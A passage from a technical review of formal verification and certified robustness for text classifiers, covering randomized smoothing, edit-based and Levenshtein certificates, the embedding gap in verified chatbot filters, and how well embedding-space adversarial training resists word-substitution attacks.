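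This approach's certificates hold with 95% confidence, so up to about one in 20 could be wrong, compared with one in 1,000 at the confidence level used for Text-CRS. As with the other smoothing methods, the guarantee applies to the vote, which here takes thousands of runs per text.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, since long texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain classifiable. This complicates the proof, because a text with an inserted word now has a different deletion rate from the original. The bound must account for both lengths and the longest sequence of words the two texts share.

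They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. At the rate seen in the CERT-ED results, that corresponds to four or five more edits. Each edit in the radius adds six or seven orders of magnitude to that number, because an edit can happen at any position and bring in any word.

### Proofs for a programmed list of edits

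Certificates without sampling also exist, but for much smaller models. In ARC-Tran, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni let the user program the permitted edits. Each edit has a rule for where it applies, a rule for what it puts there and a maximum number of uses. One edit might delete "to" or "the" once, and another might replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" once. Counting no change as a choice, "to the movie" has three choices for the deletion and three for the noun, so the perturbation set contains nine texts, some with three words and some with two.

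The verifier processes all the permitted texts together, from left to right. It groups partial texts that have reached the same point and used the same edits, then computes one set of intervals for each group. To keep the positions correct, it stores token vectors and position vectors separately and adds them only once a word's final position is determined.

This procedure comes from earlier work on recurrent networks, where each step depends only on the previous state. Attention depends on all the earlier words, and intervals covering all of them would combine edits from different texts. For example, if the rules allow one synonym swap in a two-word text, separate intervals for the two words would also include the text with both words swapped.

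ARC-Tran avoids this by rewriting attention as a running average. Suppose the first two words have values 2 and 6 and unnormalised weights 1 and 3, which gives an average of 5. A third word with value 1 and weight 4 accounts for half of the total weight, so the new average is halfway between 5 and 1, which is 3. Computing attention over all three words at once gives the same result, (2 + 18 + 4)/8. The verifier therefore needs intervals only for the current average and the total weight. This works for decoder-only transformers, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, unlike in BERT, where attention runs in both directions.

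The test used SST-2 and allowed up to two duplicated words and two synonym swaps. A duplicated word lengthens the text, so no embedding ball covers all the altered sentences. The verifier certified 9.1% of the test sentences with ordinary training and 64.8% with training designed for certification. Accuracy on unaltered sentences was almost the same, at 79.9% and 79.2% respectively.

The model had a single layer with two attention heads and no layer normalisation, so it was even simpler than most of the transformers that Shi and colleagues verified. The set of edits was also small enough to run the model on every permitted text, which showed that 72.7% of the sentences were robust. In this experiment, enumeration therefore gave a better answer than the proof.

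### Counting changed characters

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses the Levenshtein distance instead of a list of edits. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Greatt" is one edit from "great", and "graet" is two, because swapping two letters counts as two edits. A certificate of radius k proves that the label is the same for every text within k edits of the original, including texts of other lengths.

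The proof relies on a Lipschitz constant G, which limits how much one edit can change the margin. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. If the margin is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits can lower the margin to 0.5 at worst, so the certified radius is two.

The toy classifier illustrates this with words in place of characters. It now sums 2a + b over all the words in a text and subtracts 1, which works for any length. Inserting or deleting a word changes the sum of the embeddings by that word's vector, and replacing a word changes it by the difference between two vectors. If the vocabulary is "good", "decent", "bad" and "film", the longest such change is 1.118. Multiplying this by the length of the weight vector, 2.236, gives G = 2.5. The text "good good good" has a margin of 6.5, so the certified radius is two. This radius is exact, because replacing two words with "film"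 leaves a margin of 1.5, while replacing all three lowers it to −1.

A real network has further layers, and their outputs are sequences that may contain different numbers of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare these sequences with the ERP distance, which is the smallest total over all ways of aligning them. Each unmatched vector adds its own length to the total, and each matched pair adds the distance between its members. Adding "decent" before or after "good" gives a distance of 0.854, so the word's position no longer affects the distance as it did with padding. The researchers bound how much each layer can stretch this distance and multiply the bounds to get G. During training they divide each layer by its own bound, which keeps G at or below 1.

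The classifier reads characters directly, has one convolutional layer, and sums that layer's outputs over the whole text. For each dataset, the table shows the version with the most texts certified at one edit. The third column comes from running the classifier on every text one edit away.

| Data | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Actually robust to one edit | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits |
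|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

For a single edit, enumeration again proves more texts robust than the certificate does. It takes from two seconds to 16 minutes per text, depending on the dataset, while LipsLev takes less than 0.02 seconds. At two edits, enumeration ran out of time and only LipsLev returned results. The 75.3% for Fake-News comes from 50 articles, while the other rows use 1,000 texts each. Longer texts were easier to certify on AG News and SST-2, the two datasets where the researchers examined length, which makes sense because one character usually matters less in a long text.

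These proofs are deterministic, but the constraint they require lowers accuracy a lot. On SST-2 validation sentences, the design scored between 86% and 89% without the constraint, but none of its predictions could be certified. With the constraint, it scored between 63% and 67%. Always giving the same answer would score about 56%.

The method does not yet extend to BERT-style models, partly because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The tokeniser is a separate obstacle. In LipsLev's classifier, the extra "t" in "greatt" adds one character vector and leaves the other characters' embeddings unchanged. In BERT it adds a token and shifts the ones after it, and other typos replace one token with an unrelated one. A character-level proof for BERT would need a limit on how much one typed character can change the tokeniser's output. Abad Rocamora and colleagues leave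 that problem to future work.

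## When nearby vectors do not share a meaning

The certificates described so far prove that a classifier gives one label to every member of a perturbation set, but not that all those members should have the same label. If a classifier labels every text "positive", for example, a verifier could certify it at any radius around any review, even though the classifier gets every negative review wrong.

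La Malfa and Kwiatkowska use the sentence "the movie was good" to show how poorly a ball can match the set of texts that should share a label. The table sorts four variants of that sentence for a model that assigns one vector to each word.

| New text | Correct label | Can a ball around "the movie was good" contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| the film was good | positive | yes, if "film" is close enough to "movie" |
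| an enjoyable thriller | positive | no, it has three words instead of four |
| the movie was bad | negative | yes, if "bad" is close enough to "good" |
| the movie was not good | negative | no, it has five words |

A certificate that leaves out "an enjoyable thriller" is still true, but it covers less than a user might want. If the ball contains "the movie was bad", a successful certificate proves that the classifier gets that sentence wrong.

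### How a correct proof can certify a wrong answer

In the toy classifier, the safe ℓ2 radius around "good" is 0.671. If "terrible" were at (0.9, 0.5), a distance of 0.1 from "good", the certificate would cover it, and the classifier would label it "positive" with a margin of 1.3. The certificate would then be a sound proof that the classifier gives "terrible" the wrong label.

A classifier that labels both words correctly has to change its answer somewhere between them, so no sound verifier can certify a ball of radius 0.1 or more around "good". The radius in the toy case is large because of the error, and fixing the error would shrink it.

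La Malfa and Kwiatkowska explain why words with different meanings can have nearby vectors in real embedding tables. Many methods for learning word vectors place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and "good" and "bad" fit into many of the same sentences. They warn that training a model to be robust around each word could damage its accuracy, especially in sentiment analysis, which depends mainly on telling such words apart.

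The danger depends on the radius and the text. Judging by the word distances discussed earlier, many certified balls may be too small to contain an antonym. Even when a ball does contain one, replacing one "good" with "terrible" in a long review full of praise might not change the correct label.

### Two senses of "embedding gap"

*NLP Verification* (journal version 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a verified region and the meanings it is supposed to represent. The term has a mathematical and a linguistic sense.

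An embedding function turns every sentence into a vector, but many vectors do not come from any sentence. A verified region around a sentence's vector may therefore contain the vectors of few other sentences, or none.

In the linguistic sense, the gap is any mismatch the embedding introduces between distance and meaning, such as placing two unrelated sentences close together. A verified region may then contain many sentences, some of which should have a different label.

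The paper's example is a chatbot that must say it is a machine when a user asks. One user writes "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna, an open-source chatbot the researchers used to generate rephrasings, turned this into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the other party is human. If both sentences lie in one verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier treats the second as a question about identity. The researchers only suppose that these two sentences share a region, but their experiments later found real cases of the same kind.

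### A small network behind a fixed encoder

The experiments in *NLP Verification* used two datasets. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 messages related to the question "Are you a robot?" Of these, 2,720 call for disclosure, 3,400 do not, and 680 are ambiguous. The researchers counted the ambiguous ones as calling for disclosure, because an unnecessary disclosure does less harm than a missed one. The other dataset represents a scenario in which a chatbot should avoid giving medical advice, and has 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical.

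In the main experiments, a version of Sentence-BERT with 22 million parameters turned each sentence into a single vector. A small classifier then took 30 numbers per sentence as input. It had two fully connected layers, with 128 and 2 units, and about 4,200 parameters. Its test accuracy was 93.6% on the robot data and 94.5% on the medical data.

The proof covers only this small classifier, not the sentence encoder that contains the transformer. In a word-embedding certificate like those of Shi and colleagues, the verifier starts from the word vectors and carries bounds through attention and every later layer. Here the proof starts from the encoder's output, so it does not limit how far a typo can move the sentence's vector.

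This design does solve the problem of changing sentence lengths, because the encoder gives every sentence a vector of the same size, so one region can contain sentences with different numbers of words. The design also keeps verification feasible. The researchers note that one of the strongest verifiers handles networks with tens of millions of parameters, which is too few for BERT. They propose placing a small verified classifier in front of a large language model to send risky questions to a tightly controlled rule-based system.

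However, a region's contents are harder to determine than with word embeddings, because there is no finite list of sentences to check. A developer can check a given sentence by encoding it and comparing its 30 coordinates with the region, but could also get its label by running the classifier. The proof is useful mainly for sentences nobody has thought to test, and the number of those in a region can only be estimated.

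### The trade-off between verifying a region and filling it

The researchers report two percentages for each type of region. Verifiability is the share of regions the verifier proves safe. Generalisability is the share of newly generated sentences that fall inside the regions.

They began with an ℓ∞ ball, or cube, around each sentence the classifier is supposed to catch, 3,400 in the robot data and 989 in the medical data. The radius was 0.005 or 0.05. For comparison, they also drew one large box around all these sentences and shrank it to exclude known sentences of the other class. They used ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

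The generalisability test used versions of the original sentences altered with typos and word-level edits, such as repeating a word or changing a verb's tense. The medical data also included rewrites from Polyjuice, a language model trained to produce variations of a sentence. In total, there were 144,500 altered robot sentences and 11,209 altered medical ones.

| Region | Robot: verified | Robot: altered sentences inside | Medical: verified | Medical: altered sentences inside |
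|---|---|---|---|---|
| cubes, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| cubes, radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| one large box | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

Training the medical classifier to resist perturbations inside the small cubes raised their verifiability to 99.60%, but the cubes still contained only 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences. Reporting verifiability alone would make this look like nearly complete success, so the researchers want generalisability reported too.

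For cubes with the same centres, the trade-off between safety and the number of sentences covered is unavoidable. Each small cube lies inside the corresponding large one, so it is at least as likely to be safe but cannot contain more sentences. In 30 dimensions, a tenfold increase in radius multiplies the volume by 10³⁰, so there is far more space in which the classifier's answer could change.

The generalisability figures in the table count sentences in all the regions, including regions that the verifier could not certify. For example, the large box contains about half of the altered robot sentences, but its proof failed. ERAN verified none of the robot cubes of radius 0.05, so the 38.47% of sentences inside them had no guarantee.

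Loose bounds caused some of these failures. When the researchers switched to Marabou, a complete verifier, the share of medical cubes verified at radius 0.05 rose from 5.00% to 37.96%. In the robot data, it rose only from 0% to 1.79%.

### Boxes built from altered sentences

The researchers then built each region from altered sentences. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", they generated six variants with word-level edits, such as dropping "me", repeating "can" and changing "are" to "were". They encoded all seven sentences and drew the smallest box containing the vectors. A box around a list of synonyms is built the same way, except that here each point represents a whole sentence.

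A box whose sides are parallel to the axes can include a lot of empty space when the points lie along a diagonal, so the researchers rotate the data first. They use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, then line those directions up with the axes.

For the toy words "good", "decent" and "solid", the upright box has an area of 0.42 and a worst margin of −0.2, so the proof fails. The same calculation rotates these points by about 35 degrees. The new box has an area of 0.30 and a worst margin of 0.37, close to the convex hull's 0.4, so the proof succeeds.

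The researchers used Marabou to compare their rotated boxes with cubes of radius 0.05. They also trained classifiers adversarially, by searching each region for the points the classifier handled worst and training on them. Each adversarially trained classifier in the table was trained on the type of region listed in its row.

| Data and region | Verified, ordinary training | Verified, adversarial training | Altered sentences inside |
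|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes | 1.79% | 18.46% | 38.47% |
| Robot, boxes from word edits | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical, cubes | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes from Polyjuice rewrites | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

The boxes are clearly easier to verify than the cubes. Volume does not explain this, since the robot boxes have about the same average volume as the cubes and the medical boxes are larger. The evidence that the boxes contain more unseen sentences is weaker. In the medical data, the difference is 28 sentences out of 11,209. In the robot data, it is more than 13,000 out of 144,500, but many of the test sentences came from the same types of word edit that shaped the boxes, which probably gave the boxes an advantage.

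Adversarial training worked much better than adding altered sentences to the training data. On the medical data, adding Polyjuice rewrites lowered the share of verified boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%, while adversarial training raised it to 82.24% but reduced test accuracy by one percentage point.

How many boxes can be verified still depends on the verifier. On the same set of boxes for that adversarially trained medical classifier, CORA verified 29.10%, ERAN 57.36%, Marabou 82.24% and αβ-CROWN 88.41%. Marabou is complete in principle, so it must have left some safe boxes undecided, presumably because it ran out of time.

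### Wrong sentences inside verified boxes

A box can be verified and contain many sentences, but the verified class can still be wrong for some of them. To detect this, the researchers introduced embedding error, the percentage of regions built for one class that contain at least one known sentence, or altered version of a sentence, from another class. They also counted the wrong-class sentences inside the regions.

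For these experiments, they built boxes from a mixture of typos, word edits and Vicuna rephrasings. They also tried removing any altered sentence whose vector had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The table gives the results for the 22-million-parameter encoder with Marabou.

| Data and training | Boxes verified | Altered sentences of the right class inside | Boxes with an embedding error | Wrong-class sentences inside |
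|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% | 1 of 3,400 | 27 of 40,270 |
| Robot, adversarial | 15.92% | 19.00% | 1 of 3,400 | 72 of 40,270 |
| Robot, adversarial with filter | 21.89% | 21.65% | 3 of 3,400 | 101 of 40,270 |
| Medical, ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% | 0 of 989 | 0 of 12,709 |
| Medical, adversarial | 70.61% | 70.05% | 0 of 989 | 0 of 12,709 |
| Medical, adversarial with filter | 73.47% | 70.60% | 0 of 989 | 0 of 12,709 |

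The highest embedding error is 0.09%, and the researchers conclude that the problem exists but does not seem severe. That figure is three errors out of all 3,400 filtered robot boxes. However, the counts of sentences inside boxes must cover only verified boxes, because they differ between ordinary and adversarial training, which used the same boxes. About 744 of the robot boxes passed verification, so the error rate among verified boxes is 0.4%. This is still low, and a developer could discard the three boxes.

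One sentence inside these faulty boxes was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?" The certificate proves that the classifier treats this insult as asking whether the chatbot is a robot. Other errors may reflect doubtful labels. For example, the dataset labels "are robot you you a" as not calling for disclosure because it is ungrammatical, although shuffling the words of a genuine question gives almost the same text.

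The harm from such an error depends on which class the box represents. A chatbot that responds to an insult by announcing it is a machine is a minor nuisance. If the box were supposed to contain only safe requests, the same kind of error could let through a dangerous request that the certificate covers.

Embedding error also misses the kind of mistake in the paper's opening example, because it counts only sentences that started in the wrong class. Vicuna produced its question about enjoying conversation by rephrasing a genuine identity question, so the method treats it as still belonging to that class. If the question fell inside a verified box, it would raise generalisability and leave embedding error unchanged.

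Two people each checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings from the robot data and judged that 20% and 24% of them no longer deserved the original label. For the medical data, the figures were 4% and 0%, though one of the two was unsure about another 26%. The checkers often disagreed about which sentences had changed class. Vicuna also rephrased some idioms literally. For example, it turned the medical question "Where did my period go??" into a question about a lost object.

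The cosine filter can't reliably catch these cases because it relies on the encoder's own vectors. If the encoder places two sentences with different meanings close together, the filter will keep the bad rephrasing. The researchers acknowledge that the filter assumes the encoder works well, and that its scores are optimistic and hardly match human judgements.

The generalisability figures in this table also need caution. They are nearly the same as the share of boxes verified, as one would expect if most of the counted sentences had also been used to build the boxes, since a box always contains the sentences used to build it. A stronger test would use questions written by people who had not seen the boxes or the rules for altering sentences.

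The medical tests do not include negation. The researchers left it out because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" makes the correct label unclear. That was a sensible way to avoid bad training examples, but the results therefore do not show whether the verified medical boxes contain negated queries.

With adversarial training, Marabou verified at least 70% of the medical boxes for the small encoder, but about 20% for an encoder with 1.3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 2.7 billion. The larger encoders spread the altered sentences over much bigger regions.

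### Robustness defined by correct answers

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness, which requires a model to answer correctly after a change in the text. The changes follow a linguistic rule that turns a text into a set of new texts still relevant to the task. A rule for simple negation might turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and "it is false that the movie is good". The correct label changes, so a robust model has to change its answer too.

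An idealised judge, which they call an oracle, decides which texts are relevant and what their correct labels are. For film reviews, it would reject a recipe for mushroom risotto. Let p be the model's ordinary performance on the task, on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, and let p′ be its performance on the texts that the rule generates. The model is semantically robust to the rule if

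average p′ ≥ p − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. With p = 0.80 and τ = 0.05, the model must average at least 0.75 on the new texts. A classifier that always answers "positive" would get all the negated versions of a positive review wrong, so it would fail this test despite its unlimited certified radius.

The definition of semantic robustness can include word substitution, since a rule can replace words with their neighbours, but it cannot reproduce an embedding ball, because rules produce only texts. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska report that semantic robustness can improve performance on complex linguistic phenomena where models that are robust in the usual sense fail.

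The result is no longer a proof about every member of a set, because the condition concerns average performance. A model can satisfy it and still fail on particular sentences. No program implements the oracle, so people have to write templates or check generated sentences, and the result depends on how well they do this.

*NLP Verification* in effect defends the geometric approach. It argues that no algorithm can compute in general whether two sentences have similar meanings, so a perfect embedding function is impossible. On this view, machine learning has succeeded with language because it works with imperfect representations, and verification has to do the same while measuring the resulting errors. The paper adds that similar gaps exist elsewhere. For example, a large enough ball around an image can contain pictures that no longer resemble the original.

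This is a good reason not to demand a complete formal definition of meaning before verifying anything, but it does not justify any particular ball. An imperfect substitute can be nearly right or badly wrong, and the small medical cubes with their 10 sentences were close to useless. A developer can still write rules for specific changes, such as typos or simple negation, without a general theory of meaning, then check whether the classifier keeps its label for the typos and changes it for the negations.

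## Why the certificate is read as a guarantee about text

Papers on embedding balls often begin with attacks on text, such as replacing a word with a synonym. A reader can easily conclude that a certified review is safe from those attacks. That conclusion rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The model gives the same label to every input in the certified ball.
2. A harmless edit moves each word's vector by less than ε.
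3. A harmless edit replaces words only at the certified positions and keeps the number of tokens the same.

Conclusion: no harmless edit changes the label.

The argument is valid. If the premises about distance and form are true, every harmless edit produces an input inside the ball, where the label is constant. But the verifier proves only that the label is constant inside the ball. The other premises are claims about language and about one model's embedding table, which have to be checked separately.

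### Where the argument fails

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide figures that test the premise about distance. They worked with BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, and let every coordinate of every token vector move by up to a radius of 0.001 or 0.002. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary to its nearest neighbour. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. Even the closest two tokens are therefore 15 times as far apart as the larger radius allows, so no token replacement satisfies the premise. This assumes that the radius and the distances refer to the same stage of the model, which matters because BERT normalises its vectors after the lookup.

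The premise about form fails for edits that change the number of tokens, such as inserting "really" or typing "greatt" for "great".

The certificate does support a weaker conclusion, that for this model and this text, replacing certified tokens with other tokens inside their balls cannot change the label. This is useful if the balls contain other tokens. For BERT-tiny at a radius of 0.002 they contain none, so the conclusion is true but covers no edited texts.

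If a harmless edit were defined as one that moves each vector by less than ε, the original argument's premise about distance would be true by definition. But the conclusion would then apply only to those edits, and not necessarily to the edits a human reader would consider harmless.

### How papers word the claim

Liu and colleagues, whose verifier BuFFeT produced larger radii on deep models, name synonym substitution and variations in tokenisation as threats to text classifiers. They write that certification can "eliminate the concern about these attacks within a given ε-ball". This claim is correct because it is limited to the ball, and they include a similar limit when they define the verification problem. However, it would also be true of a ball that contains no synonyms, and therefore no synonym attacks. The quoted sentence also says, without this limit, that certification "ensures the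 reliability of model deployment", which the proof does not support.

The qualifier matters even more for tokenisation. A tokenisation attack gives the model the same text cut into different pieces. If "lossless" is split into three pieces instead of two, the input's embedding matrix has an extra row, so it lies outside every ball around the original.

In the paper that introduced ARC-Tran, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni write that perturbing embeddings within a norm "only captures word substitutions". They argue that verifiers should also handle insertions and deletions, and they are right that a norm ball cannot. But a ball captures only those substitutions whose vectors lie inside it, so the phrase overstates its coverage and could lead a reader to think that earlier verifiers had already dealt with word substitution.

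Zhang, Huang and colleagues state more explicitly that their balls represent continuous changes to vectors "rather than discrete word substitutions", and they report the distances between tokens that show why. They also call this the standard model in earlier transformer verification. That is accurate for balls, though some of that work also certified robustness to substitutions from synonym lists.

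### How the misreading arises

The certificate is read as a guarantee about text partly because of the method's history with images. Shi and colleagues wrote their algorithm for a sequence of input vectors, which they call "frames", and used text classification as a running example. The algorithm works whatever the vectors represent, but the usual reason for choosing a ball comes from images.

Shi and colleagues also assume that few positions change, because an imperceptible attack may not need to change many. "Imperceptible" fits a slightly altered pixel, but a reader can see a replaced word, however close the two words' vectors are.

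Some definitions of a text attack make closeness in embedding space look the same as synonymy. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), which studies a training method for images and text, defines a text attack as replacing words with their nearest neighbours within a fixed Euclidean distance in embedding space. Under that definition, each replacement lies inside any ℓ2 ball around the original word whose radius exceeds the cut-off, provided the ball and the cut-off both use the classifier's own embedding table. But synonym lists often come from a separate table, such as counter-fitted GloVe, and words that are close in that table can be far apart in the classifier's.

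The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Liu and colleagues call a moved vector a "perturbed word" and describe their experiments as single-word perturbations. In ordinary English, a perturbed word would be a misspelling or a replacement. "Perturbed embedding" would be just as short and much clearer.

Papers also do not always report word distances alongside certified radii. Shi and colleagues reported both in 2020. For their three-layer Yelp model, the average certified ℓ1 radius was 0.284, while the nearest label-changing word was 15.041 away on average. With both numbers, readers can see that the radius is only about 2% of the distance.

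Liu and colleagues also use the ℓ1 norm, but their main plots rescale the older method's radii to run from 0 to 1. This makes it easy to see which verifier does better, but removes the scale a reader needs to compare ε with a word distance. A second set of plots shows the unscaled radii, also to compare verifiers. Liu and colleagues describe the larger radii as "greater safety boundaries", although changing the verifier does not change the classifier.

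Shared benchmarks make different certificates look comparable. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that BERT-tiny's output was certifiably stable on 95 of 100 SST-2 inputs at a radius of 0.002. Xu and colleagues certified an ordinarily trained transformer on 65.0% of SST-2 sentences for up to one synonym swap. The first result would look better in a table headed "certified on SST-2", although only the second certificate covers word replacements, namely any single swap from the synonym list. The models also differ, and the 65.0% counts only sentences that the model classified correctly.

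The 95% is also not strictly proven, although Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe all their certified results as sound. For the whole network, they don't use a guaranteed limit for one error term, but estimate it by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials on BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which is good evidence but can't rule one out.

### What embedding balls are good for

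Balls are still a useful test for verifiers, because researchers can fix the model, the texts, the positions and the norm, then attribute any difference in radius to the verifiers. Shi and colleagues did this with smaller versions of their Yelp model. A method that carried linear bounds forward through the network gave an average ℓ2 radius of 0.599 in 12.4 seconds. A method that traced every bound back to the input gave 0.947, but took 140.4 seconds. Combining the two gave 0.946 in 26.0 seconds. The combination is the best choice here, and the comparison requires no assumptions about synonyms.

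Synonym lists would make verifiers harder to compare, because two laboratories with different lists could get different results from the same verifier. A radius also shows small improvements that a pass-or-fail test on a fixed list could miss.

#### Finding the words a classifier depends on

Shi and colleagues proposed ranking words by radius and tested the idea on 100 random SST sentences. They used a one-layer transformer and perturbed one position at a time.

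For each word, they divided the certified ℓ2 radius by the length of the word's vector. They treated the word with the smallest ratio as the most important and the word with the largest as the least important. Dividing by the length also removes the scale problem, because rescaling the embedding table changes the radius and the length by the same factor.

SST includes sentiment ratings for individual words, from 0 for very negative to 4 for very positive. The researchers scored each selected word by how far its rating was from the neutral value of 2. They compared the radius with the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when the vector starts to move, and with the distance to the nearest label-changing word.

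| Measure | Average score of the most important words | Average score of the least important words |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Distance to nearest label-changing word | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The radius did best on both measures, and the words it ranked least important were almost all neutral. In ten Yelp reviews, the words it ranked most important included "terrible", "great" and "best", while those it ranked least important were mostly full stops and "the".

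Surprisingly, the measure based on real replacement words did worse. This may be because it depends on where the vocabulary's words happen to lie in embedding space, while the radius reflects the classifier's sensitivity in every direction.

The experiment assumes that a sentiment classifier depends on words with strong sentiment. Ranked by radius, "diner" was the most important word in one Yelp review. That would be correct if the classifier had learned to rely on "diner", but it would score badly on this test because the word is neutral. The experiment also used only a one-layer model. In deeper networks, the bounds might be looser at some positions than at others, which could change the ranking.

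Shi and colleagues conclude that their bounds are "meaningful in practice". Their results support this for ranking words, a use that doesn't require either of the premises about harmless edits.

#### When something really does move the vectors

An embedding ball is also appropriate when the vectors themselves can change. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give gradient-based attacks and prompt tuning as examples. In prompt tuning, developers train extra input vectors and feed them to the model alongside the text. These vectors need not match any token, and someone with access to them could alter them slightly and reach points no typed text can produce.

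Rounding the embedding table to save memory is another case. If the rounding moves no entry by more than 0.002 and leaves all the other weights unchanged, an ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.002 covers the effect on a given text. The certificate must apply to every position, and ε must be measured at the table. Balls also suit transformers that process sensor readings, such as the lane-departure models that Liao and colleagues verified.

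Zhang, Huang and colleagues also used certificates to decide which attention head they could remove with less harm from a network trained on an artificial task. The inputs were lists of numbers with no underlying vocabulary. The network had 1,218 parameters and two attention heads per layer, which are copies of the attention calculation that run side by side. The certificates showed that one head's attention hardly changed within the ball. The task required attention to follow the input, so that head was contributing little.

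Across 20 training runs, average accuracy under attacks of size 0.05 was 84.5% after removing the more stable head and 78.5% after removing the head chosen by its gradient. The researchers call this a minimal proof of concept, and it also shows that stability is not always desirable.

The same verifier can process regions built from texts. For BERT-tiny, the researchers drew regions around groups of five paraphrases with equal numbers of tokens. These regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as the ball of radius 0.002. Inside the ball, two attention heads both passed every test. With three groups of paraphrases, the verifier could certify that the most-attended token stayed the same in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other. These results concern attention, not the predicted label, but a developer interested in paraphrases would learn more from these regions than from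 the ball.

### Whether robustness to vector changes helps against text attacks

A model that resists small changes to its word vectors might also resist real attacks, even when the attacked texts lie outside its certified balls. The best evidence for this comes from adversarial training in embedding space, which trains the model on small, harmful changes to those vectors.

FreeLB, an early version for text, appeared in 2019 and builds each change over several gradient steps. FreeLB++ followed in 2021 with larger changes and more steps. Bouri and colleagues compare both with ordinary training and with PGD, a standard attack from image research that can also generate changes for training. They use BERT-base as the classifier on two tasks, IMDB film reviews and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question.

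The table shows the percentage of texts that each model still classified correctly under three attacks, based on 1,000 test texts per task. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, while TextBugger can also change characters.

| Training | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextBugger | QNLI, TextFooler | QNLI, BERT-Attack | QNLI, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
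| PGD | 26.0 | 21.0 | 18.9 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 27.9 |
| FreeLB | 29.0 | 21.7 | 22.9 | 12.8 | 21.4 | 29.8 |
| FreeLB++ | 45.3 | 40.6 | 36.6 | 16.4 | 20.7 | 30.2 |
| ART | 85.3 | 72.9 | 78.3 | 64.5 | 43.4 | 42.3 |

Training on moved vectors helps models resist text attacks. On IMDB, FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 45.3%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.1% to 93.2%. It also improved accuracy under TextBugger, whose character edits can change the number of tokens and so take a text outside any ball. The model can therefore benefit even when the attacked text lies outside the training ball.

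FreeLB does not use a synonym list, yet on IMDB it did better under all three attacks than Dong and colleagues' method, which trains on convex hulls of synonyms and scored 19.4%, 11.0% and 14.1%. Some cells for other methods in the published comparison are blank, which suggests Bouri and colleagues took at least some of the figures from earlier papers. Small differences between methods may therefore reflect different test conditions.

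The benefit varies a lot between tasks. On QNLI, FreeLB++ reached only 16.4% accuracy under TextFooler, and plain FreeLB did slightly better than FreeLB++ under BERT-Attack. Even on IMDB, TextFooler caused FreeLB++ to misclassify about half of the reviews that it classified correctly without an attack.

Newer methods score much higher. SMAAT, which Altinisik and colleagues described in a 2024 paper on adversarial training, reached 77.9% under TextFooler and 60.8% under BERT-Attack on IMDB. ART, which Bouri and colleagues propose, computes a limit on how strongly each attention output can respond to each input coordinate, then trains the model to keep those limits small. It does not search for attacks during training.

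ART involves both a proof and a measurement. For one attention output Z, let A_j be the limit on its response to input coordinate j, and let δ_j be the change in that coordinate. Bouri and colleagues prove that

|Z(X + δ) − Z(X)| ≤ Σ A_j |δ_j|.

If two coordinates have limits of 0.5 and 2 and both move by 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.25. The inequality limits how much one attention output can change when the vectors change, but it doesn't cover the final label. The 85.3% in the table was measured on texts. It doesn't follow from the inequality or prove that the surviving reviews are safe.

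ART's advantage also depends on the attack. On QNLI, it beat the best earlier method by 36.9 percentage points under TextFooler but by only 5.2 under TextBugger. Bouri and colleagues attribute the large gain partly to TextFooler's use of gradients, which their training method makes smaller. That explanation is doubtful because the original TextFooler ranks words without using gradients, by deleting them and observing how the scores change. The gap is still a good reason to name the attack when reporting robustness to text attacks.

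These results strongly support embedding-space training as a practical defence. They are weaker evidence that certified radii predict how well a model withstands text attacks, because the accuracy tables do not pair texts with radii. A better verifier or a rescaled embedding table can also increase a radius without making any text attack less successful. A direct test would divide each text's certified radius by the distance to the nearest other word, then check whether texts with higher ratios survive attacks more often.

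### What a report on certificates needs to include

*NLP Verification* calls for precise ways to measure and report the embedding gap, and for more transparent benchmarks. For balls around word vectors, readers need the following facts before they can draw a conclusion about text:

- The exact model and tokeniser, including any layers that the researchers simplified to make verification easier.
- How the researchers chose the texts, how many they tried, and whether the certified label is the correct one or only the predicted one.
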